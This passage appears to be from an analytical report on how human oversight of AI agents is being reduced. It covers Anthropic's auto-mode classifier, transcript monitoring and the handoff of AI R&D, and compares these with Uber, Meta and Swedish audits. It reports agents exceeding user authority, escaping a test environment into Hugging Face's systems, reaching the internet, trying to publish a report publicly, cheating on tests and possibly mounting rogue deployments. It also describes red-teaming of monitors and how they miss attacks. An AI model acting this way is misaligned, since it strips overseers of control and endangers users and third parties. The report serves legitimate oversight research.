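The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and programmers might look harder at a command that could destroy their own work. But programmers can also face hundreds of prompts in a working day, along with a deadline, which might make them less careful.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) got much better results from people outside the software industry. In one version of the study, 34 participants approved or denied 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants saw few prompts, all in plain language, and stopped 59.6% of these seven actions.

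In another version, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant. The ten included all seven unrequested actions, but participants stopped only 53.9% of those. Some may have wanted a lounge pass, so the comparison with dangerous commands is loose.

Yan's results suggest that Anthropic compared its classifier with an unusually weak form of human approval. Anthropic did not test prompts that were rarer or easier to understand. Still, the gap it found is large. Even if real programmers were four times as vigilant as the testers, they would stop about 54% of the commands, well below 89%.

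The classifier's score may also overstate its performance, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. In March, it had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic called that "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been checking each action carefully. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. That test was meant to be hard and does not estimate everyday performance, but it gives reason to doubt that the 89% would hold when the user's instructions are vague.

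### Evidence from real use

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each on a scale from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Unrequested harm scored 7 or higher in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

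These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say what fraction of the sessions in each mode its systems flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each caused serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe.

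Users also chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random. Auto mode was still optional in those months, and the people who chose it may have been more experienced. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual mode for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. However, Claude works about nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the old default, which probably gives it more chances per session to do damage.

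If the model that grades the sessions overlooks the same dangers as the classifier, it will miss the harm that the classifier let through, and auto mode will look safer than it is. The production figures are consistent with the experiment, but they would not be convincing alone.

### Outside tests and the vendor's interest

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks looking for ways past the check. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

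Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the method and the lessons but gives no miss rates, so those figures come only from Anthropic's report. Apollo also sells a monitoring product for AI agents. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would normally do, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack Claude with instructions hidden in material it read during a task. None of the attacks worked against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with the permission checks off, so the result is reassuring about Claude but provides little evidence about the classifier.

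Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that the classifier was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about hidden instructions. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

Anthropic benefits from the change it was evaluating. In its announcement, it promotes auto mode as a way to leave its newest models running for hours on large tasks, which increases use of Claude. It also reports that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. But users chose the mode themselves, so the busiest programmers may have adopted it first. Pull request counts also have the weakness that Amazon's engineering leaders warned about.

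Anthropic voluntarily published the 17% miss rate and the warning about careful reviewers. But it chose which tests to run, and nobody outside the company has repeated the experiment with the testers.

### Could the classifier share Claude's blind spots?

The agent and its classifier come from the same company, and in March the classifier was a Claude model. Ghanem worried about this kind of pairing. Using another company's classifier might not help much, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

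Anthropic tried to keep errors from passing between Claude and the classifier by limiting the classifier's input. The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands Claude tries to run, but not Claude's explanations or the web pages and files Claude has read. Claude's explanations therefore cannot lead the classifier to accept a bad command. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it also received the omitted material.

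Claude and the classifier still share some inputs. Anthropic's guide says that both read the same file of project instructions. If that file wrongly describes a live database as a test copy, Claude may try to delete the database, and the classifier may allow it.

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, studied this kind of failure in payment approvals. Twelve small AI monitors each checked a proposed payment against one of three records, such as an invoice. Every attack that reliably got a monitor to approve a fraudulent payment came through one of these records, and it fooled only monitors that read that record. Zanolini recommends requiring approval from monitors that read different records and adding a check with fixed rules that persuasive text cannot change. Claude Code's fixed prohibitions can serve as that check, but only for actions that someone has listed.

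The 52 real cases are more informative than the experiment with the testers about how much Claude's and the classifier's blind spots overlap, because Claude did not come up with the dangerous commands in that experiment. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had asked Claude to tidy up a code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Claude had presumably interpreted the request just as broadly, so the two models seem to share this error.

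The 52 cases probably understate the problem. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, so they exclude any mistake that everyone overlooked. Measuring the overlap directly, as Ghanem proposes, would be a better test, but Anthropic's published results do not include this.

A flaw in the classifier would also matter more than one person's inattention, because it exists at every company that uses the classifier until Anthropic fixes it, while tired programmers overlook different commands on different days. However, the fix also reaches all of those companies quickly.

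### Where people still say no

Claude can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, but only 3% of requests to perform a single action.

People who turn down two plans in five are evidently reading them. The two rates do not measure accuracy, since someone may reject a sound plan as a matter of taste and most single actions deserve approval. But a plan describes a whole task in ordinary language, and users know better than any software whether it is what they want. A permission prompt requires them to judge the side effects of a technical command, perhaps for the fiftieth time that day. People are therefore most attentive to the question that the classifier most often gets wrong, which is what the user has agreed to.

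In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely.

Reviewing the finished work has limits too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults with no visible symptoms, and they were often highly confident while missing them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they work, because reviewing the results does not reliably catch errors and some errors are irreversible. This is a good argument for having a check during the work, which could prevent an irreversible error such as deleting a database, but a weaker one for having a person approve every step, given how few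 dangerous commands the testers stopped.

Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when a high-stakes change affects live systems. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for most of his work, but leaves it and checks each action by hand when a session can alter the company's live infrastructure. His sessions usually last about twenty minutes, so he may finish before his attention fades. A short session would not be enough by itself, since even the fresh testers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands, but Kunsman, unlike them, knows the systems and will have to answer for any damage.

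## Human review of AI agents inside the companies that build them

An engineer who runs one agent for twenty minutes can check its actions by hand. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering at Anthropic, including building the next versions of Claude. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals are gradually passing all of AI research and development to such agents. The paper calls this process "handoff" and warns that it weakens human oversight.

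Pistillo and colleagues work for Apollo Research, whose business includes monitoring products for AI agents. Apollo could therefore profit if governments demand more oversight, but most of the figures in its report come from the AI companies, and news reports on Anthropic's figures largely match those in the report.

### Doing the work, reviewing it and deciding

Pistillo and colleagues divide handoff into three parts. Agents take over the work itself, such as writing code and preparing training data. They take over reviewing other agents' work for harmful behavior and quality. They also take over decisions, such as which experiments to run and whether to release a model. Handoff is complete only when agents do all of this with no person involved.

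By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from more than 80% in May. OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor.

These figures measure how much the agents do, but not how independently they do it. In September, Anthropic began publishing a measure of independence as part of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

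By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from under 1% in February according to Mint, or 1% in March according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. Anthropic worked out the levels from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentage.

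### The review arithmetic

Anthropic runs two kinds of automated monitor on the internal platform that its agents use most. The online monitor checks every action before the agent can carry it out, much as the classifier does in auto mode. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. The offline monitor reads transcripts of what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 a week. Other AI systems filter and summarize those, and people review about 50 of the most urgent.

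The offline monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags a week means the agents produce between 50 million and 100 million transcripts in that time.

| Stage | Transcripts a week | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce | 50 to 100 million | All |
| The offline monitor flags | About 100,000 | One or two in 1,000 |
| People review | About 50 | One in 1 to 2 million |

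In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues say only that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity. That limit is at least a hundred times higher than the share they calculated for Anthropic, but it also covers OpenAI. OpenAI's figures from March 2026 imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' coding sessions went to review. The two companies count different things, so these figures don't show that OpenAI's staff look more closely.

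The 50 reviews include only safety reviews of flagged transcripts, so they leave out most of the ordinary supervision at Anthropic, such as when an engineer asks Claude for a new feature, reads the result and sends it back. Even when Claude leads a task, a person is supposed to approve the output.

A transcript may also record very little work. At 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, the agents would have produced roughly 220 to 440 million in August. If those transcripts cover the same work as the billion decisions that the online monitor examined, the average transcript contains only about two to five decisions, and a large project could run to thousands of transcripts. If each project produced 5,000, the agents would complete at least 10,000 projects a week, and the 50 reviews could cover a tiny part of up to one project in 200.

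The monitors select the 50 transcripts that look most serious, so the 50 are not a random sample. Suppose 100 transcripts a week contain something dangerous. If the monitors rank 40 of them among the top 50, people see 40% of the dangerous transcripts while reading one transcript in a million. If the monitors miss all 100, people see none of them. People read the same share of transcripts in both cases, so that share doesn't measure how well the system works.

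The most important cases may be very rare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR thought these agents might well have been able to set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating without any person's knowledge, and might have had a motive to do so. Whether a person ever reads about such an event among 50 million transcripts depends almost entirely on the automated stages.

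It would therefore be more useful to know how many serious problems get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. According to Anthropic's August risk report, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, the company "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarizing and human review steps. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Apollo has used planted flaws to test automated monitors at both companies, but no company has published a similar test of its human reviewers.

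### Volume outgrew the reviewers

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced that people would stop reviewing agents. Human review mostly became less thorough as the agents produced more. In February, Claude led almost none of Anthropic's R&D, and people did nearly all of it themselves or directed it closely. Six months later, they were supervising a quarter of the R&D less closely. Pistillo and colleagues give no earlier count of the transcripts people read, so nobody can calculate the fall in safety review directly.

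If a person needed five minutes per transcript, reading 50 million a week would take more than 100,000 full-time reviewers, so some reduction in human review was unavoidable. But reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts would take only about 210 reviewers, which a company of Anthropic's size could probably afford. Choosing to stop at 50 may still be sensible, because most of the flags may be false alarms, and reviewers who see little else could end up like Brandwine's nurse.

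Anthropic published the figures itself, so its managers know how few transcripts people read, and they have let this continue. The reduction in human review therefore counts as an approved removal of monitoring, even if nobody formally decided on it.

The automated monitors check a billion decisions a month before agents act on them, which no team of reviewers could do. As at StrongDM, the company may be monitoring more than before while people do less of the monitoring. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the monitors share the agents' blind spots, a risk that Pistillo and colleagues say both Anthropic and METR have raised.

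When human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, the company had an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change before it could merge, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A retrospective test found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website for Claude users. Existing checks had missed those bugs, so the automated reviewer adds some protection. The test did not measure how many bugs it would miss that a person would catch, and Anthropic does not say how many changes people still read.

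### Why the last check looks the most expensive

The companies hand over review mainly to gain speed. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which Claude sessions spent around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. If agents never had to wait, those sessions would finish about five times as fast. Some of that waiting is unrelated to review, because people are also away sleeping or in meetings.

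The pressure to remove human checks grows as a company removes them. Suppose a job takes 20 hours of agents' work and four human checks of 20 hours each, for a total of 100 hours. Dropping one check shortens the job to 80 hours and makes it 25% faster. Dropping the last check shortens it from 40 hours to 20 and doubles the speed. The last check therefore gives the largest proportional speedup when removed, though a careful company will have kept its most important check until last. The owner Jensen and Meckling describe would still keep that check if it prevented a large enough loss, which this calculation leaves out.

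Competition also gives the companies a reason to cut human review. Anthropic has written that once models help build their successors, an early advantage could turn into a lasting lead. A company that believes this may see a slow review as a risk to its whole business.

Anthropic also says it would like the industry to slow down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September 2026, and the company says it expects its published measurements would change if developers coordinated. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one company would accomplish much less than a coordinated one, because it would mainly change which company leads. The argument is consistent, though critics may find it convenient. It describes a passive loss of control, in which people give up control through delegation and competition without any AI system opposing them.

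### How fast people respond

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers of monitoring that OpenAI has built. The first looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use. Finally, investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene, so human responders mainly see what AI systems select for them.

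OpenAI tested the expanded system on a recording of an earlier incident, in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but it may not apply to new kinds of failure, because OpenAI knew about the incident when it expanded the system.

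In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Most of the delay came after human review began, perhaps because it took time to understand what the model was doing or to decide whether to abandon the run.

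Anthropic's reviews are slower. The company says they almost always take place within a week of the activity, or within a few days when a model is new. That may be soon enough to notice a worrying pattern of behavior, but it is too late to stop a damaging action, so prevention depends on the online monitor. Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a sudden surge in serious flags. At 50 reviews a week, clearing 5,000 of them would take almost two years, though they accept that a company could speed up in an emergency.

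### The decisions people still make

Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that companies are increasingly handing major decisions to AI, including safety assessments and deployment, and cite the rise to 26% as evidence. The figure does not support this, because a person still supervises and approves the work that Claude leads. They later describe decision-making as the least advanced part of the handoff. People still set the broad direction of research at these companies, and senior officers or safety committees still decide whether to release a model.

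Smaller decisions, such as how to design an experiment, are shifting to agents faster. In an Anthropic project published in April 2026, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work and designed every experiment themselves. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

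Anthropic has also compared Claude's judgment with its researchers'. It had models suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. Another Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore often correct a person's bad decision, but always following its suggestions would mean abandoning many good decisions.

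A person who formally makes a decision may be following an AI agent's lead. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favor. The strength of that influence is hard to judge without knowing how often they would have chosen the same option unaided. Still, the trial is a good reason to ask how an approval came about, as well as who signed it.

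Anthropic has said it is considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions as agents take on more R&D, but it has not said which decisions. Pistillo and colleagues suggest candidates such as large training runs, new deployments, and any decision to weaken the oversight of AI agents. Without such a rule, an agent with enough authority could approve less monitoring of other agents. This would not be an approved removal, because the principals would not have chosen it.

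Pistillo and colleagues expect handoff to be complete between 2027 and 2028, a timeline they attribute to the AI companies. They cite a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and OpenAI's plans for an automated researcher. A company could build an AI capable of developing its successor and still require a person to approve each step. Pistillo and colleagues define handoff as complete only when agents also have the authority to act alone, so the date depends partly on what the companies permit.

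### What METR was able to check

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied internal data and interviewed employees for about 11 weeks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

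METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Its findings support Anthropic's claim that people still direct the research, but METR assessed the pace of progress and did not test whether 50 reviews a week are enough.

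Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, as he acknowledged.

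Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears directly on human review. If human checks were not slowing Anthropic much, the case for removing more of them is weaker than it looks from waiting times alone. But the checks may have stopped being an obstacle only because the company had already reduced them.

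METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold for automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. A company that sets its own threshold and judges when it has crossed it has some reason to delay that judgment, so a second opinion is useful even when the evidence is unclear.

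Outside reviewers do not always get such access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also wrote for METR but had only Anthropic's internal report as evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing. Reviewers working on those terms can find weak arguments in a company's account but cannot confirm what its staff did.

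### Requests for outside auditors

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set a common reporting standard. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) Companies would report how many serious problems both monitors and people miss, and how long people take to deal with the ones they catch. They would also list the decisions reserved for people and disclose any that an agent made anyway. Independent assessors would check the reports, and companies could give sensitive details to the government in confidence.

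Anthropic has promised part of this voluntarily. It plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators are supposed to verify safety practices, report incidents and track measurements such as those of agent oversight. METR's experience suggests that the terms of these evaluations will matter. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through METR's assessment.

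Pistillo and colleagues cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, 2026, as a sign of government interest in placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They also cite a California law approved that month and a bill in Congress, both of which aim to establish independent verification organizations. But they say existing and proposed laws mostly do not require companies to disclose details of handoff or to let independent evaluators assess it.

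If every large AI company hired an outside auditor, the public would learn little from knowing that a particular company had one. Lenders in Britain likewise learned little from audits while the law required them. The public could learn much more from the auditors' findings if the audits covered the review of AI agents and the companies published the results.

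## What the cases share and where they differ

In each of the six cases, the people in charge ended some form of monitoring or let it shrink. Sweden has the fullest record on company audits, and StrongDM is the clearest example for code review. Amazon reportedly tightened its code review, so it does not belong in the comparison.

| | Uber | Swedish companies | Meta | StrongDM | Claude Code | AI companies |
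|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Removed** | Second operator in test cars | Compulsory audit | Human review of most product changes | Human code review in one team | User's approval of most actions | Human reading of most agent activity |
| **Approved by** | Managers of the self-driving unit | Parliament, then each company's shareholders | Officer in charge of privacy reviews | Co-founder and technology chief | Anthropic, as a default that customers can change | Managers who let coverage fall |
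| **Who bore the risk** | Other road users | Tax authority, lenders, suppliers | Users | Customers | Users, their employers and people whose data they hold | The companies and possibly the public |
| **Replacement** | Tablet for taking notes | Inspections of a few new companies | Questionnaire and automated decision | Hidden scenarios judged by an AI model | AI classifier | Automated monitors |
| **Who produced the evidence for the change** | Uber | Government | Meta | StrongDM | Mostly Anthropic | Mostly the companies |
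| **Reversal** | Done after nine months, with few cars | Recommended, but refused | Possible, but many reviewers have gone | Easy for new code | Immediate | Only partly possible at this volume |
| **Known result** | One death; the second operator's effect is uncertain | Lower reported sales; cause disputed | Unknown | Working software; defect rate unknown | Many more dangerous commands stopped in a test | Share of problems missed is unknown |

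### Reasons and grounds

All six changes offered savings in time or money, but only some of the people in charge said so at the start. Sweden's government made the cost of audits central to its proposal. Anthropic was just as direct about Claude Code. Vorwerck writes that once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, human oversight "becomes the bottleneck". StrongDM's rules begin with the question "Why am I doing this?", and McCarthy gives the implied answer, that the model should be doing it instead. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* quotes Meta as wanting to "streamline decision-making", though the company mostly stressed consistency.

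Uber and the AI companies are the exceptions. Uber's first explanation was about note-taking, and the AI companies do not appear to have announced any decision to review agents less.

The savings were sometimes smaller than expected. Swedish companies saved less in fees than the government had forecast. Denmark introduced a cheaper alternative to the full audit in 2012. *Relief of the statutory audit obligation* (2019), a report by Rigsrevisionen, the Danish national audit office, found that companies saved far less than the official estimate.

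In every case except Sweden's, the company could cite a new tool, but the tool did not always do the job of the check it replaced. Uber's tablet took over the second operator's note-taking but not the watching. The NTSB also found that Uber's own braking system was in some respects less capable than the Volvo system Uber had switched off. The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* reports that Meta said language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas". That would have been a weak argument for the new risk reviews if, as Meta's deputy privacy chief said, the software only applied rules that people had written.

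Uber is the only case in which a clean record was clearly one of the reasons for reducing monitoring. Before the crash, its fleet had driven that Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the company's records list no earlier collision with a pedestrian in automated mode. But when something has not happened in n attempts, statisticians usually still consider a rate of up to 3/n plausible. For 50,000 trips, that is about one collision in 17,000 trips, or three in the next 50,000. Some of the trips also had a second operator on board, so they were weak evidence about the safety of driving with only one.

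Anthropic cited a different kind of record, the share of permission prompts that users approved. Its experiment with planted commands was much more useful, because a high approval rate does not show how many dangerous commands got through.

### Whether anyone being monitored wanted less of it

There is no public evidence that an AI system asked for less monitoring or caused it in any of the six cases. This means little for the two oldest cases, since the Swedish audits involved no AI and Uber's driving software could not influence staffing.

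Today's agents are more capable of such influence, and they do sometimes work around obstacles. StrongDM's agents cheated on narrow tests. At Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt. Working around an obstacle to finish a task is very different from campaigning to have a check removed. But none of the published accounts describes anyone looking for this kind of campaigning, for example by reading what agents had advised while managers were considering the change.

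People who were being monitored had clearer reasons to want less monitoring. In Sweden, the owner who dropped the audit was usually also the manager whose books the auditor would have examined. Meta's product teams launch faster when nobody outside the team reviews their work. Uber differs from both cases because at least two of its former operators thought the company had removed the second person too early.

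Some of those being monitored dropped more monitoring than the rules allowed. Riksrevisionen found that about 5,400 Swedish companies went without an audit at some point from 2011 to 2015 although they were too big to qualify for the exemption. Most hired an auditor the following year, but no authority was checking whether companies complied. Violations also became harder to spot after the reform, because most companies without an auditor's report were now exempt, whereas previously all of them had been breaking the law.

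Many Claude Code users had also reduced their own monitoring before Anthropic changed the default. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance. Anthropic does not say how many of these users had their employer's permission. The classifier adds a check to sessions that would otherwise have had none, but Anthropic did not override defaults that users had chosen themselves, so it is unclear how many of those sessions gained one.

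### Whether anyone tested the replacement

Only Anthropic published a direct comparison of the old check with the new one, a week before the default changed. It had also tried the new check on its own staff. Two members of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026) that "almost every single person" at the company used auto mode. The classifier once stopped Claude from shutting down about 2,000 groups of running programs and deleting machines in the middle of training jobs. Anthropic shared the risk and could lose its own training runs, so it had a good reason to find out whether the check worked.

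Sweden learned only afterwards that its new inspections achieved little. At the AI companies, human review shrank gradually, as it did at the software firm that He and colleagues studied. When review declines gradually, there is no launch date by which someone must show that less review is safe.

An untested replacement is less worrying when other protections remain. Few remained at Uber. A programmer using auto mode may still have fixed rules, backups and a colleague who reads the finished code, though not every company keeps all of these.

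Governments promised to check the results later but did not do so on time. In 2018 the Swedish government acknowledged that neither it nor its predecessor had followed up the audit reform, and it declined to order a general evaluation. In 2012 Denmark let small holding companies, which own stakes in other companies, go without an audit, and the business ministry promised parliament an evaluation by 2016. According to Rigsrevisionen, the evaluation was not carried out until 2018. In the meantime the responsible agency stopped its yearly follow-up, even though a draft analysis in 2015 had pointed to more errors in these companies' accounts. The tax ministry had expected the change to require about ten more full-time inspectors, but the tax administration did not increase its checks.

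When the Danish evaluation finally came, it found that unaudited holding companies had more errors in their accounts than audited ones but complied with tax rules equally well. The tax finding is weak evidence about whether Swedish hairdressers hide sales, because holding companies rarely have customers who pay in cash. The evaluation also found no significant difference in errors between companies that bought a full audit and those that bought a lighter review. The companies chose their own level of checking, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a cheaper check can sometimes be nearly as effective as an expensive one.

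### How easily the owners could change their minds

A Claude Code user can go back to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut. Uber took nine months to return to the road with two operators per car, although it probably already had enough operators. At the time of the crash, its Tempe center employed 254 of them for 40 cars, so it could have put a second person back in each car by running fewer cars or shorter hours.

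Removing monitoring is much harder to reverse once the people who did it have gone. Meta has laid off many of its reviewers. According to Öhman (2020) of Mid Sweden University, Sweden's supervisor of auditors had to push through changes to make the profession more attractive. About 70% of the eligible companies founded after the reform had no audit in 2015, compared with just over half of the older ones, so restoring the requirement would mean a first audit for many owners. Inflation is slowly undoing a little of the reform, because Sweden has not raised the size limits for the exemption since 2010. Företagarna complains that fewer and fewer companies qualify as a result.

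Restoring a check also does not make up for the time without it. StrongDM could lift its ban on code review in a day, but its engineers would have a large amount of code that no person had read, and they might be out of practice. An AI company that hired a thousand reviewers tomorrow would still have months of unread transcripts, and any harm done in the meantime might be permanent.

Who can reverse the decision also matters. A programmer who distrusts auto mode can turn it off if the employer allows it. Pedestrians in Tempe could not ask for a second operator, and Meta's users cannot choose to have a person review the features they use.

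### How the cases became public

Uber's decision became well known because a woman died and a federal agency investigated. Reporters learned of Meta's plan from leaked documents. StrongDM described its own method, and Willison (2026) wrote about a demonstration the team gave him. Anthropic announced auto mode to customers it hoped would use the feature. Much of what is known about human review inside AI companies comes from figures the companies chose to publish. Apollo Research compiled many of these figures after saying in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it would give significant attention to AI handoff that year.

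Publicly known cases are a poor way to learn how often removing a check causes harm. Suppose 1,000 companies drop similar checks, and 100 of them (10%) suffer serious harm as a result. If outsiders hear about half of the failures and 1% of the successes, they will know of 50 failures and nine successes, and the practice will appear to fail about 85% of the time. If companies instead publicize a fifth of the successes and only five failures come to light, outsiders will know of 180 successes and five failures, and the practice will appear to fail less than 3% of the time.

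The successes missing from these cases are probably mundane. A manager who drops a pointless approval step and saves an hour a week has no reason to tell a reporter. The missing failures may include harm that nobody traced to the removed check, partly because that check was how the company would have found out. Nobody can say whether the missing successes outnumber the missing failures.

The Swedish audits are the main exception, because Riksrevisionen studied the exempt companies whether or not anything had gone wrong. That makes Sweden the best of the six cases for judging typical effects, although it is the furthest from AI. Denmark shows how easily even a public reform can escape attention. Its tax ministry warned in 2012 that the change could seriously weaken compliance, but the warning became public only in 2018, through a freedom of information request. Parliament's accounts committee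 then asked for the inquiry.

### How far the comparison carries to a company run by AI

None of the six cases is a company run entirely by AI. The closest is Anthropic, where Claude led about a quarter of AI research and development by August 2026 and people still supervised the work. The bottleneck arithmetic should apply even more strongly to a company where a human check is the only slow step. As in these cases, it should also be hard to know what a discarded check would have caught.

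The role of employees carries over less well. A manager at Uber warned executives about the test cars, and people at Meta made it possible for outsiders to assess its plans by talking to NPR. A company with almost no human staff would have few people who could do either. Its owners might have much better records than Uber's, since software can log every action, but they would need someone independent to read them. They would also have no former reviewers to call back.

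The six cases also barely cover a situation that may well arise in an AI-run company, where the owners ask their agents how much monitoring to keep. Uber's managers, for example, did not ask the driving software whether it needed a second operator.

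## Whether the owners' approval rules out drift

When the owners end a check, the organization is following their direction, which is a reason to think it has not drifted. Economists, AI researchers, lawyers and people who study industrial accidents have all worked on versions of this question, and they disagree about how strong a reason this is.

### Choosing how closely to look

Deciding how closely to supervise is part of running a business. Owners who could never reduce monitoring would have less control over their company, because they would have to keep paying for checks they no longer wanted. On this view, owners who approve the removal of monitoring are exercising that control.

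Aghion and Tirole's model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) supports much of this. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A subordinate looks for a good project and recommends one, and the boss can also investigate. If she learns enough, she picks the project she prefers. If she learns nothing, she approves the subordinate's proposal, because a project she picked blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though she could overrule him at any time.

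The boss's expected gain is

U = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

Here B is what her preferred project is worth to her, E is the chance that she learns enough to choose it, and e is the chance that the subordinate learns enough to recommend a project. When the subordinate's preferred project goes ahead, she gets a fraction α of B on average, so α measures how well his choices suit her. Investigating costs her g(E).

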